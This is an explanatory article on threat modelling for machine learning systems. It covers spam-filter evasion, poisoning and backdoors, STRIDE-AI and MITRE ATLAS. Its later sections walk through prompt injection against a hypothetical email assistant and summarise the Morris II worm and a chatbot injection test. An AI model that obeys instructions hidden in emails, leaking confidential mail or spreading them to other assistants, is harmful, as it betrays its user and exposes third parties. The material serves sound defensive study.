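# Staged threat modelling for machine learning systems: describing attackers, simulating attacks, measuring impact and choosing countermeasures

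## The four steps and why they are taken before deployment

Staged threat modelling is a method for finding and repairing the weaknesses of a machine learning system before it goes into service. Threat modelling in general means working out what an attacker could target in a system, who the attacker might be and how the attack would run, in order to decide what to protect. Software engineers have long done this for ordinary programs, with the help of catalogues such as STRIDE. In the four-step version for machine learning, the designer describes an attacker, simulates the attack that this attacker would choose, measures the damage and designs a countermeasure, then repeats the steps. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) formalised the method; the paper's journal version dates from April 2014.

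### A spam filter and the attacks on it

The spam filter is among the field's oldest examples and is one of the easiest to follow. Its builders collect several thousand emails and label each as spam or legitimate. These emails are the training data. During training, a learning algorithm uses them to work out which words indicate spam and how strongly. The result is a model, in this case a classifier, which is a procedure that assigns each new email to one of the two classes. The builders then test the classifier by running it on labelled emails they kept out of training and counting its mistakes.

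Many spam filters are linear classifiers, as Lowd and Meek noted in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Such a filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email and labels the email spam if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose "prize" has the weight +3, "urgent" +2 and "meeting" −2.5, and the threshold is zero. An email containing "urgent" and "prize" scores 5 and goes to the junk folder. If the spammer writes "pr1ze" instead, for which the filter has no weight, the score falls to 2. If the spammer also adds "meeting", the score falls to −0.5 and the email reaches the inbox, where the recipient can still understand the offer.

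In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly. Researchers who work on images usually call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, mentions an early case in which researchers fed a spam filter spam that contained ordinary, harmless words, and the retrained filter began to treat legitimate mail as spam. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly but mistake a stop sign carrying the trigger for a speed-limit sign. An attacker can publish such a model and wait for other people to build products on it.

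Some attacks are meant to obtain information. Model extraction reconstructs a model or its behaviour from its answers to queries. Model inversion also uses queries, but to recover private data, such as the stored face or fingerprint template of somebody enrolled in a biometric system. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data.

Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, so that the model follows them instead of its user's or developer's instructions. The attack matters most when the model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line.

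### Why an ordinary test does not measure security

Cross-validation is the usual way to estimate how well a classifier will perform. The builders divide, say, 1,000 labelled emails into five parts of 200. They train a model on four parts and test it on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been used once for testing, and average the five results. Each email is therefore used to test a model that was not trained on it.

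The average is a sound estimate only if the emails that arrive after release follow the same distribution as those in the collection, a condition statisticians call stationarity. Biggio and colleagues locate the failure in this condition. An attacker who studies the filter and rewrites her messages shifts the distribution towards emails that the filter gets wrong. Reshuffling old mail cannot produce the email with "pr1ze" and "meeting" in it, because nobody had a reason to write it before the filter existed. A filter could score a correctly calculated 99 per cent in cross-validation and still miss most of the next month's spam.

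Attackers' adaptation to a classifier differs from ordinary data drift, which happens as people write about new things and vocabularies change. Some learning algorithms cope with drift, but Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that these algorithms don't allow the change to depend on the classifier, as it does when spam changes in response to a filter. Biggio and colleagues add that the evaluations have different purposes. An evaluation under drift measures how quickly a classifier recovers after a change, whereas a security evaluation is meant to find the attacks worth countering before release.

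Their remedy keeps the resampling and alters what is in the samples. Let *x* stand for the description of an email (which words it contains) and *y* for its class, spam or legitimate. The emails of each class are then a mixture:

p(*x* | *y*) = p(*x* | *y*, attacked) × p(attacked | *y*) + p(*x* | *y*, untouched) × p(untouched | *y*)

The factor p(attacked | *y*) is the share of emails in class *y* that an attacker has manipulated. Untouched emails keep the distribution of the original collection, so stationarity still holds for them. Cross-validation is the special case in which the attacked share is zero everywhere. To study evasion of a spam filter, the designer sets the share to one for spam in the test data and leaves the training data unchanged. To study poisoning, she manipulates the training data and may leave the test data unchanged. The distribution of the attacked emails, p(*x*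 | *y*, attacked), is still unknown. There are no attacked emails to collect before release, so the designer has to make them.

### Image spam, and two ways to defend

The history of image spam shows the harm in waiting for real attacks instead of simulating them first. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers had been misspelling incriminating words and padding their emails with innocent ones, and filters had adapted. In 2005 the spammers moved the whole message into an attached picture, which text filters could not analyse. Image spam arrived in large volumes in 2006 and 2007. Defenders began to store signatures of known spam images to block repeats, and to extract text from suspect pictures with optical character recognition. The spammers then covered their pictures with random noise, which made them look rather like the distorted-letter puzzles websites used to keep out spam bots. Defenders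 responded by training classifiers on low-level visual features of the images. Volumes have since declined, though the spammers went on inventing other tricks.

Each of these defences came after the attack it was meant to stop. In reactive defence, the designer waits for an attack, studies samples of it, and then retrains the classifier or adds features that expose it, so the attack works until the fix is ready.

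In proactive defence the designer plays both sides before release. She works out the relevant threats, simulates the attacks, measures what they do to the classifier, fixes what needs fixing and repeats the exercise on the repaired system. A team that had done this with a text filter in 2004 might have wondered about attachments, put a sales pitch into a picture, watched it sail through and added a check for images. (Whether the team would have thought of pictures is another matter.)

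Biggio and colleagues tie this to the principle of security by design, under which a designer does not count on the attacker remaining ignorant of how the system works. Security by obscurity, by contrast, relies on keeping some of the details secret. They argue that proactive work slows each round of the arms race, though it does not end it. The attacker must spend more time, skill and resources to find a way in, so the system stays secure for longer with less supervision. Their experiments measure how classifiers degrade under attack, not this slowing effect.

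Biggio and Roli think that reactive defence may be more convenient and more effective than a purely proactive approach in some applications. Defenders can run honeypots, which are online services deliberately left vulnerable to collect fresh spam and malware. They can also retrain the classifier often on what they collect and have experts check its decisions. Unlike simulation, these measures let defenders respond to attacks that nobody imagined in advance. Biggio and Roli borrow the phrase "unknown unknowns" for such attacks and regard them as a primary open problem, which proactive work can mitigate but not remove.

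### The four steps

Each step hands its output to the next.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the attacker | The purpose and design of the system; what the designer knows about people with a motive to attack it | An attacker model: a stated set of assumptions about one attacker's goal, knowledge and capability |
| 2. Simulate the attack | The attacker model; the classifier or its learning algorithm; clean data | Attack samples: the altered inputs or training data that best serve the attacker's goal within her limits |
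| 3. Measure the impact | The attack samples; clean test data; a measure of performance | Performance at each attack strength, beside the performance without an attack |
| 4. Design a countermeasure | The measured loss and the attack that caused it | A changed system, or a reasoned decision to leave it alone |

The invented spam filter can illustrate one round of the four steps. In step 1, the designer writes down that the attacker wants as much spam as possible delivered, knows every weight in the filter, and can change at most two words in each spam email. The attacker cannot change legitimate mail or the training data. The limit on changed words is the attack strength, and the designer will want to test several limits.

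In step 2, the designer takes spam that she kept out of training and looks for the changes that lower each email's score most. The email with "urgent" and "prize" starts at 5, and there are three possible changes: disguising "prize" lowers the score by 3 points, inserting "meeting" by 2.5 and disguising "urgent" by 2. If only one change is allowed, the lowest possible score is 2, and the filter still catches the email. The best pair, disguising "prize" and inserting "meeting", brings the score down to −0.5.

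Step 3 measures this across the whole collection. Suppose the filter catches 97 of 100 spam emails when they are unaltered, 88 after one change to each and 31 after two. An ordinary test would have shown the designer only the first figure. The designer can use the other figures to choose between designs. In the spam experiment by Biggio and colleagues, eight filters performed almost equally well in the ordinary test but very differently under attack.

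In step 4 the designer might look for a filter with more even weights, so that no two words make such a large difference and the spammer has to alter more of the email. Biggio and Roli list this among the countermeasures that researchers had proposed before 2010. Changing the weights also changes which words are best for the spammer to alter, so the designer has to repeat the simulation and measurement rather than just replay her old attack emails. If the new filter also reads attachments, the spammer can manipulate those too, and she needs to revise the description from step 1.

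### From spam evasion to a general method

Biggio and Roli date the field's first seminal work to 2004, and wrote their survey partly to correct the impression that the field began in 2014, when researchers showed that imperceptible changes to an image can fool a deep neural network. In the 2004 work, Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between two players, each with costs and gains. A heavily altered email sells less, so the spammer alters it only if getting past the filter is worth more than the lost sales. The researchers computed the changes that would get a given email past a standard filter at the lowest cost to the spammer, and then the filter's best response to a spammer who makes those changes. Their work therefore included both simulation and a countermeasure, but for a single kind of attacker who knows everything about the filter. Dalvi and colleagues conceded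 that such complete information was unlikely in practice, but thought that each side could usually make a rough guess.

Lowd and Meek called the assumption unrealistic a year later. Their attacker starts with one email that the filter labels as spam and one that it lets through, and learns the rest by sending more messages and seeing which get through. She doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter, only to find a message that passes and still sells, using a manageable number of queries. Lowd and Meek answered the worry that such research helps spammers by arguing that learning the vulnerabilities of current classifiers is the only way to fix them.

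In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues looked beyond spam and asked whether machine learning can be secure at all. They developed a taxonomy of attacks, which Biggio and colleagues summarise with its later extensions. It has three axes. The first is the attacker's influence. A causative attack interferes with learning, while an exploratory attack exploits a trained classifier. The second is the kind of security violation. In an integrity violation the attacker gains access to something the classifier protects, in an availability violation legitimate users lose access, and in a privacy violation the attacker obtains confidential information. The third is specificity, ranging from targeted attacks on one or a few samples to indiscriminate ones. For example, changing words to get any and all spam delivered is an exploratory, indiscriminate attack that violates integrity. Poisoning a filter until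 it throws away legitimate mail is a causative attack that violates availability.

Biggio and colleagues used this taxonomy to define the attacker's goal, added itemised assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and capability, and supplied a procedure for producing the attacked data. Their four steps differ slightly from those in the table: define the attack scenario, model the data, construct the training and test sets, and evaluate performance. The list ends with measurement, and they describe the design of secure classifiers as a separate open problem. The table's countermeasure step comes from their account of the proactive arms race, in which the designer models the adversary, simulates the attack, evaluates its impact and develops countermeasures if the impact warrants them.

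*Wild Patterns* presents the same cycle as three "golden rules". "Know your adversary" covers describing the attacker. "Be proactive" covers simulating attacks and measuring their impact. "Protect yourself" covers countermeasures, including reactive ones against attacks that have already happened.

### The argument in five premises

A designer who follows the steps measures a system's performance under simulated attack before release, but her goal is to reduce harm from real attacks after release. The method therefore depends on an argument connecting the two. Biggio and colleagues do not set out this argument as a series of premises, but it needs five. If all five hold, the system that loses less performance in the simulation will also do less harm in service.

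1. Goal, knowledge and capability are enough to describe the attackers who matter. Biggio and colleagues add that the attacker is rational, in the sense that she picks the best attack her knowledge and capability allow. This is what lets a description determine an attack, so that there is something definite to simulate.

2. Optimisation finds attacks at least as damaging as theirs. If the designer's search has found the worst that anyone can do within the stated limits, a real attacker under the same limits can do no worse, and the measured loss is a ceiling. Biggio and Roli accordingly speak of upper bounds on the loss when the simulated attacker knows everything about the system.

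3. The measured loss of performance tracks real harm. The measurement counts misclassified emails; the harm consists of stolen money, infected computers and important messages that nobody received. The premise is that when the count goes up the harm goes up with it, and that of two filters the one with the smaller loss is the safer one to run.

4. A countermeasure that improves the measurement also reduces the harm. This does not follow from the premise that loss tracks harm, which concerns a system as it stands. Here somebody has altered the system in order to move the number, and the harm has to move too.

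5. The system and the attackers met after release are those that the designer modelled. The filter in service is the filter from the simulation, in the same surroundings, and the people attacking it have the goals, knowledge and limits that she wrote down at the start. Cross-validation needs future mail to resemble past mail. The staged method does without that assumption for attacked mail, and needs future attacks to lie within the range of the simulated ones.

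## Listing the threats to a whole machine learning system

A security team is less likely to overlook an attacker if it first lists the threats to the whole system, and then chooses from the list which attackers to describe in detail. Spammers are the obvious attackers of a spam filter, but the attackers of larger systems are harder to identify. For example, a bank might spend months simulating customers who disguise fraudulent payments, while a data supplier it never considered poisons the training data of its fraud detector.

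A threat list is useful because it covers many possible attacks, while an attacker model describes a particular attacker precisely. An entry on the list can be as short as "someone poisons the training data through the feedback form". That is enough for the designer to consider the form, but not to simulate an attack. A simulation needs more detail, for example that the attacker can submit 50 of next month's 1,000 training emails, can choose their labels and doesn't know the filter's weights. A designer who has worked all this out may still not have considered that somebody could steal the model. An attack missing from the list is missed at every later step, because nobody will simulate it or measure its impact.

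### Drawing the system and its trust boundaries

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) describes a typical procedure for listing the threats to a system. The team states the security properties the system should have, surveys the system's assets (anything in it worth protecting) and their connections, selects the assets that matter, lists the threats to each, and checks whether known attacks show that the system is vulnerable. In machine learning, the assets include the labelled training data, the validation data that developers use to decide when to stop training, and the model's outputs.

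Their example comes from a European solar power company that predicts equipment failures. Sensors at the power stations send readings to a data logger, which signs them cryptographically. The company's platform labels the readings and streams them to an outside machine learning platform. The predictions come back to a dashboard that employees use to plan maintenance.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data pass from a less trusted party, and asks what could go wrong at each one. An attacker could corrupt the training stream by injecting readings that never came from a power station, or by flipping the labels on genuine readings. Mauri and Damiani rule out injected readings because the loggers sign what they send, but they keep flipped labels on the list because the company adds the labels after the loggers have signed. A team that had only noted "training data: signed"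 in a spreadsheet could easily have missed the threat of flipped labels.

The boundary of a machine learning system is not always obvious. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own security reviews, includes the training data and the people who supply them. Reviewers following it should assume that an attacker has compromised both. In one of its examples, a company trains its models on oil-futures data from a well-known and trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the figures, so the company's model learns from poisoned data even though nobody has touched the company's own servers.

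Marshall and colleagues supply questions for the review meeting. The team should ask who can contribute to the training data, how anyone would notice tampering, and whether the team could go back to an earlier version of the model. It should also ask whether the model returns raw confidence scores, which an outsider could record and use to copy the model. They considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, partly because there were no standard ways to detect it. They also warned that attacking the ordinary software underneath a model was still easier than attacking the learning itself, so the drawing has to include web servers and software libraries too.

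### STRIDE and its versions for machine learning

STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft for ordinary software. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat, each of which violates a security property. Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI keeps the categories but rewrites the properties for machine learning. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) present a separate framework, also called *STRIDE-AI*, that instead matches each category with a kind of attack on a model.

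| Category | In ordinary software | Property, according to Mauri and Damiani | Attack, according to Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker takes on another user's identity | Authenticity: the output verifiably comes from the model | A fake service poses as a trusted model and collects users' prompts |
| Tampering | An attacker changes data in the system | Integrity: unauthorised parties cannot change or add to information in the model's life cycle | Poisoning of the data or the model |
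| Repudiation | An attacker deletes the record of an action to deny it | Non-repudiation: nobody can deny that the model produced its output | Somebody disables the logs, so that nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | An attacker steals sensitive information | Confidentiality: use of the model exposes only its input and output | Repeated queries recover training data |
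| Denial of service | An attacker uses up resources that the service needs | Availability: the model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise | Inputs that make the model use as much time and energy as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker gains an administrator's rights | Authorisation: only authorised parties can present inputs and receive outputs | Prompts that get a language model past its safety rules |

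Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality precisely. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records, then replaces one patient's record with a random one and trains a second model. The first model keeps that patient's record confidential if an observer can learn no more about the patient from the first model than from the second. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and gives each new case the label of the closest one, fails this test. The definition covers leaks in which the attacker only asks the model questions she is allowed to ask.

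Marshall and colleagues list eleven threats instead of sorting threats under the six headings. Most come with a severity rating and a "traditional parallel", a comparable problem that a software engineer would already know. For instance, a backdoor in a model from an outside supplier is like a compromised software update. They include the parallels because security engineers and data scientists rarely have each other's training. Mauri and Damiani object that Microsoft's approach never defines the security properties, so a reviewer has a list of attacks without a statement of what the system should guarantee.

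Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe their threat modelling in four steps. The team maps the flow of data from collection to the model's answers and marks the trust boundaries. It goes through the six categories at each boundary. It then draws attack trees, which have the attacker's goal at the root and the different ways of reaching it as branches. Finally it chooses countermeasures according to a risk score:

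risk = likelihood × impact

Likelihood and impact each run from 1 to 5. An attack that needs large resources and for which no public tools exist has a likelihood of 1, and one that a beginner can run with automated tools has a 5. An impact of 1 means a negligible loss of quality, and 5 means a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data. Scores of 20 or more are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium and anything lower is low. (The caption to their scoring matrix puts critical *above* 20, which matters because their only worked case scores exactly 20.)

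The chatbot in that case was built on Llama-3-8b, a small open language model. It answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz identified prompt injection through the emails as a threat and rated its likelihood 4 and its impact 5. They ran 50 hostile prompts, of five kinds, three times each, and 80 per cent of the attempts succeeded. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and enclosed each email in markers that set it apart from the instructions, the success rate fell to 15 per cent. They lowered the likelihood to 2 and the score to 10.

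The drop in the success rate is large, but it was measured on a single chatbot in a sandbox, and any reply that strayed from the chatbot's task could count as a "success". The new likelihood score of 2 is harder to justify on their own scale, which rates the skill and tools an attacker needs, because neither defence makes the tools scarcer. The 2 presumably reflects the lower success rate, in which case the two likelihood scores measure different things.

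### The threats to an email assistant

A hypothetical email assistant is a good example because it reads text from strangers and can act on it. When the user wants a reply, the assistant searches her mailbox for related emails and adds them to a language model's prompt, along with her request and the developers' instructions, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes the reply, and the assistant sends it from the user's address. The developers rent the model from an outside provider and retrain it every month on past correspondence.

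A team drawing a diagram of this system would mark a trust boundary where mail arrives from the internet, another where the company exchanges data with the model provider, and a third where the model's text is sent as an email. It should also mark the step from the mailbox to the prompt, which is easy to overlook because the company controls both ends, but a stranger may have written the text that crosses it. The monthly retraining needs a boundary for the same reason.

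| Category | Threat to the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A sender forges the address of the user's manager, and the assistant treats the email as the manager's |
| Tampering | An attacker sends a stream of emails written to end up in the monthly retraining and change how the model replies |
| Repudiation | The assistant sends a damaging reply, and no log shows which email led to it |
| Information disclosure | An incoming email contains instructions to quote confidential correspondence in the reply |
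| Denial of service | An attacker sends very long emails that exhaust the company's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | An outsider, who is entitled only to send the user mail, gets the assistant to search the mailbox and send messages in the user's name |

STRIDE sorts threats by their effect, so the disclosure and the elevation of privilege appear separately, even though one email containing a prompt injection could cause both. The separate entries do no harm as long as the team notices that one countermeasure might deal with both.

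The authorisation property is harder to apply to an assistant that reads incoming mail. Mauri and Damiani define it to mean that only authorised parties may present inputs to the model, so any email from a stranger violates it. The team has to restate the property so that strangers may supply text for the model to read but not instructions for it to follow. This distinction is hard to enforce because both appear as text in the prompt.

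### What ATLAS and the other catalogues add

The STRIDE table doesn't show the order in which an attacker would act. A team that needs this can use ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which the US research organisation MITRE modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact.

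A team might put together the following attack on the email assistant. The attacker learns from a company blog which assistant the staff use (reconnaissance). She tests different wordings of an email on a similar model of her own (attack staging) and sends the one that works best (initial access). The assistant retrieves the email and follows the instructions in it (execution). The email stays in the mailbox, where later searches retrieve it again (persistence). The assistant copies confidential messages into a reply to the attacker (exfiltration) and sends a colleague an email containing the same instructions, which the colleague's assistant then reads (lateral movement).

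*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a worm that spreads between email assistants through emails containing a prompt that makes a model repeat the prompt in its output. In tests on assistants loaded with messages from the Enron dataset, these emails could make an assistant copy sensitive information from the retrieved messages into the text it generated. The researchers also measured how the worm's performance changed with the number of retrieved emails, the model and the number of hops between assistants. PromptRiskDB's *Morris II Worm*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS record, breaks the attack into seven steps.

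A team using STRIDE alone would be most likely to miss persistence and lateral movement. It would have listed the leak, but might not have considered that the hostile email stays in the mailbox and can spread. Describing an attack as a chain of steps also helps the defender, who needs to break the chain only once. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that MITRE's staff mapped incidents involving the agent OpenClaw to ATLAS, drew out the flow of the attacks and looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely.

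ATLAS includes some attack methods that have worked only in research. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique has carried a maturity label since September 2025 to show how strong the evidence for it is. The labels are "Feasible", which means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" and "Realized". PromptRiskDB shows "realized" for taking data out through an agent's own tools, for instance by having it send an email, but only "demonstrated" for indirect prompt injection, which reaches a model through content such as a web page. These labels don't contradict each other, because an agent can also leak data through a malicious tool without any injected prompt. For the email assistant, they are a reason to examine the permission to send email closely.

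STRIDE includes repudiation, but none of the 16 tactics in ATLAS corresponds to it. The tactics describe what an attacker wants to achieve, whereas being able to show later why an assistant sent a message is a concern for the company that runs it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out that ATLAS also has no procedure for assessing a particular system.

Two further catalogues serve narrower purposes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2 in its 2025 edition). Mauri and Damiani describe its 2019 draft as an attempt at a common language for future standards, so that two teams who write "poisoning" mean the same thing. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) keeps a list of ten vulnerabilities in applications of language models, starting with prompt injection, and runs a separate initiative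 on agents. A team could check its own list for gaps against OWASP's in an afternoon, but it would still need the drawing to find out where in its system each vulnerability could occur.

### How complete the lists are

STRIDE's categories suit systems in which an attacker breaks a rule, but evasion often breaks none. The spammer who writes "pr1ze" is allowed to send email, does not impersonate anyone and changes no stored data, and the filter adds up its weights as its designers intended. Marshall and colleagues compare evasion to elevation of privilege when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and to denial of service when any wrong answer will do. Mauri and Damiani place it among the threats to raw data. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz have no row for it in their table, although they recommend a software tool for testing it. An analyst who relied on the table alone could miss evasion,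 even though the field began with it.

Each category also requires a yes-or-no judgement, but a classifier makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. Mauri and Damiani's definition of availability requires "useful" outputs. The invented spam filter caught less spam with each change the spammer made, and the definition doesn't specify when the filter stopped being useful. The designer can use a threat list to decide that evasion is worth simulating, but she needs the simulation to measure the loss.

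Threat lists can go out of date. None of the eleven threats in Microsoft's 2019 list is prompt injection. The closest is "neural net reprogramming", in which someone uses a crafted query to make a model do a task its creator did not intend. Marshall and colleagues remark that the usual response would be to disable the offender's account, but this would not stop someone who attacks an email assistant, because that attacker has no account to disable. ATLAS has grown quickly to keep up. In September 2025 it contained 112 entries, made up of 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. By August 2026 the training company EC-Council counted 170 techniques, presumably including sub-techniques, which is about 50% more. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates monthly and has added many entries on agents and language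 models. Some of the growth reflects new kinds of system, but a team that checked its assistant against the 2025 catalogue should still check it against the current one.

A longer list of threats can be harder to use. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning listed 78 risks for a generic machine learning system. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* reviewed the list and found that it felt redundant, because entries overlapped (data confidentiality and data storage, for example) and some recurred from component to component. The review likens the list to a library and contrasts it with a prompt such as STRIDE, which a team can keep in mind during a meeting. It adds that one can test usability by watching whether the intended readers can work with the document.

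A trial in which separate teams analysed the same system could also test whether they would produce the same list, but neither of the STRIDE-AI papers reports one. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and plan a study with several assessors. Mauri and Damiani's paper also shows signs of this problem. Their general table assigns raw data four properties but not integrity, even though the same row describes an attacker who secretly modifies raw data. In the solar power example, they assign the raw data stream only authenticity and integrity. The method leaves this choice to the expert, and another expert could reasonably choose differently.

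Assessors can also disagree about how to rank the threats. Mauri and Damiani use DREAD, an older scheme in which an assessor rates each threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the ratings. They gave tampering with the solar company's training data 4.4 and spoofing 4.0. If a colleague had rated the damage from spoofing at 8 instead of 5, its average would have risen to 4.6, above tampering. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective, and use it only for a quick preliminary assessment.

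A controlled study of coverage would give the same drawing to several teams working separately and compare their lists. Suppose team A lists 12 threats to the email assistant, team B lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Team A has found 6 of B's 10, or 60 per cent. If A finds 60 per cent of all threats, its 12 imply a total of about 20. The teams have listed 16 between them, so they have probably both missed about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. The calculation assumes that the teams miss threats independently. Two teams using the same STRIDE table would tend to overlook the same threats, so the true number missed is likely to be higher. Researchers could also score a list written by a language model this way, and a good candidate would be the planned AI agent that Cunningham and Dotter mention, which will draw on ATLAS.

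Even a complete list would mix threats that researchers have tested with threats that people have only imagined. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that carried out attacks and published their code or data. The attacks concentrated on prompts and reasoning, memory and tools, mostly with a single agent. Attacks that persist, run over a long period or involve complex groups of agents received less attention. Baek and colleagues caution that this finding describes the studies they selected, not the whole literature.

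They also argue that sorting threats along a single dimension hides the route an attack takes, and propose four labels for each threat: the part of the system affected, the boundary crossed, the property violated and the kind of agent researchers have tried it on. The email that leaks correspondence would have labels for memory and tools, for outside content, for confidentiality and for a single agent. The labels are more informative than a single STRIDE heading but don't show the order of events, so a team would still have to write out the steps, as it did with ATLAS.

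## Describing the attacker: goal and knowledge

To turn an entry on a threat list into an attacker model, the designer writes down what the attacker wants, what she knows about the system and what she can change. The goal determines which attacks count as successful, and the attacker's knowledge determines how well she can plan one. Once she has a plan, the limits on what she can change restrict how she can carry it out.

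### The three parts of a goal

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's goal by its security violation, attack specificity and error specificity. Security violation (of integrity, availability or privacy) and attack specificity (targeted at particular samples, or indiscriminate) come from Barreno's taxonomy. Error specificity, which was added later, describes whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer (error-specific) or accepts any wrong answer (error-generic).

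Error specificity matters only for classifiers with more than two classes, such as those that read traffic signs. A spam filter has just two, so spam can only be mistaken for legitimate mail.

| | Specific error | Generic error |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The stop sign at one junction reads as a speed-limit sign | The stop sign at one junction reads as anything but a stop sign |
| Indiscriminate | Every sign reads as a speed-limit sign | Every sign reads as some other sign |

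Researchers who study adversarial examples use "targeted" differently. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) calls an attack targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Biggio and Roli call this distinction error specificity. An attack that makes the stop sign at one junction read as anything else is therefore targeted in the earlier sense, because it is aimed at one sign, but untargeted in this one, because any wrong class will do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) adds a third usage, in which a targeted attack is aimed at one or a few defenders and an indiscriminate one affects many.

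The confusion can distort comparisons of results. Any image that the classifier mistakes for a speed-limit sign also counts as a generic error, so under the same limits the best generic attack succeeds at least as often as the best specific one. A designer who compares "targeted" success rates from two papers may be comparing an easier task with a harder one.

### From a goal to an objective function

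To simulate an attack, the designer needs an objective function, a number that rises as the attacker gets closer to her goal. Biggio and colleagues give two examples. For an indiscriminate integrity violation, it can be the share of malicious samples that the classifier gets wrong. For a targeted privacy violation, the attacker might try to recover one person's biometric template from the system's answers while sending as few queries as possible.

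For a single input, Biggio and Roli build the objective from the scores that the classifier gives to each class:

generic error: (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the true class)

specific error: (score of the wanted class) − (highest score of any other class)

An attack succeeds when its objective is above zero. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a stop sign the scores 4.0 for "stop", 2.5 for "give way" and 1.0 for "speed limit". The generic objective is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, or 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5. For an attacker who wants "speed limit", the specific objective is that label's score minus the highest other score, or 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0. A sticker changes the scores to 2.2, 2.8 and 1.5. The generic objective is now 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6, so an attacker who wanted any error has succeeded. The specific objective is 1.5 − 2.8 = −1.3, so the attacker who wanted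 "speed limit" has not.

### Goals other than a wrong label

In a latency attack, the attacker aims to slow the model down with an input that makes it do far more work than usual. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that the prediction may stay the same, often by design, so a team that monitors only accuracy may not notice. The attacker doesn't need to flood the system with requests, because a single well-formed input can take a disproportionate amount of computation. The paper cites a report of one innocuous-looking prompt that drew tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) from a language model trained to reason at length before answering.

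Such inputs are also called sponge examples. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the researchers who introduced them reported roughly 30-fold increases in energy use and latency on language models they had full access to. In a test on a commercial translation service, one sponge input raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to several seconds.

Biggio and Roli define an availability violation as compromising functions that legitimate users rely on, which covers sponge attacks. Their table of attacks is narrower, because it describes availability violations as misclassifications and leaves the cell for availability attacks on test data empty. Error specificity does not apply to sponge attacks, since they need not cause an error. Attack specificity still applies, since a sponge example slows one query, whereas the poisoning attack in *Energy-Latency Attacks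 via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) increases energy use and latency for every input the poisoned model handles.

The objective function has to measure resource use instead of error, and the right measure depends on the attacker's goal. If she wants to drain a sensor's battery, every extra joule helps her. If she wants a car to brake too late, extra computation helps her only if it makes the car miss a deadline. Gu and colleagues stress that a large increase in a model's resource use may or may not make the whole system fail. Suppose a car must react within 150 milliseconds and normally takes 100, including 10 for its object detector. An attack that makes the detector five times slower raises the total to 140, which is still in time. If the detector normally takes 40 of the 100 milliseconds, the same attack raises the total to 260, which is too late. A designer who simulated only the detector would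 find the same fivefold slowdown in both cases.

Prompt injection is harder to fit into the scheme, because the attacker usually wants the system to take an action. Suppose an attacker emails the hypothetical assistant from the previous section to make it forward confidential correspondence. The leak is a privacy violation in the everyday sense, but Biggio and Roli reserve that term for obtaining information by reverse-engineering the learning algorithm, and this attacker learns nothing about the algorithm. She also makes the assistant send a message that its user never asked for, which looks more like an integrity violation. The designer can record both violations. Since no class label is wrong, the designer can also replace error specificity with whether the attacker needs one particular action or would accept any misbehaviour.

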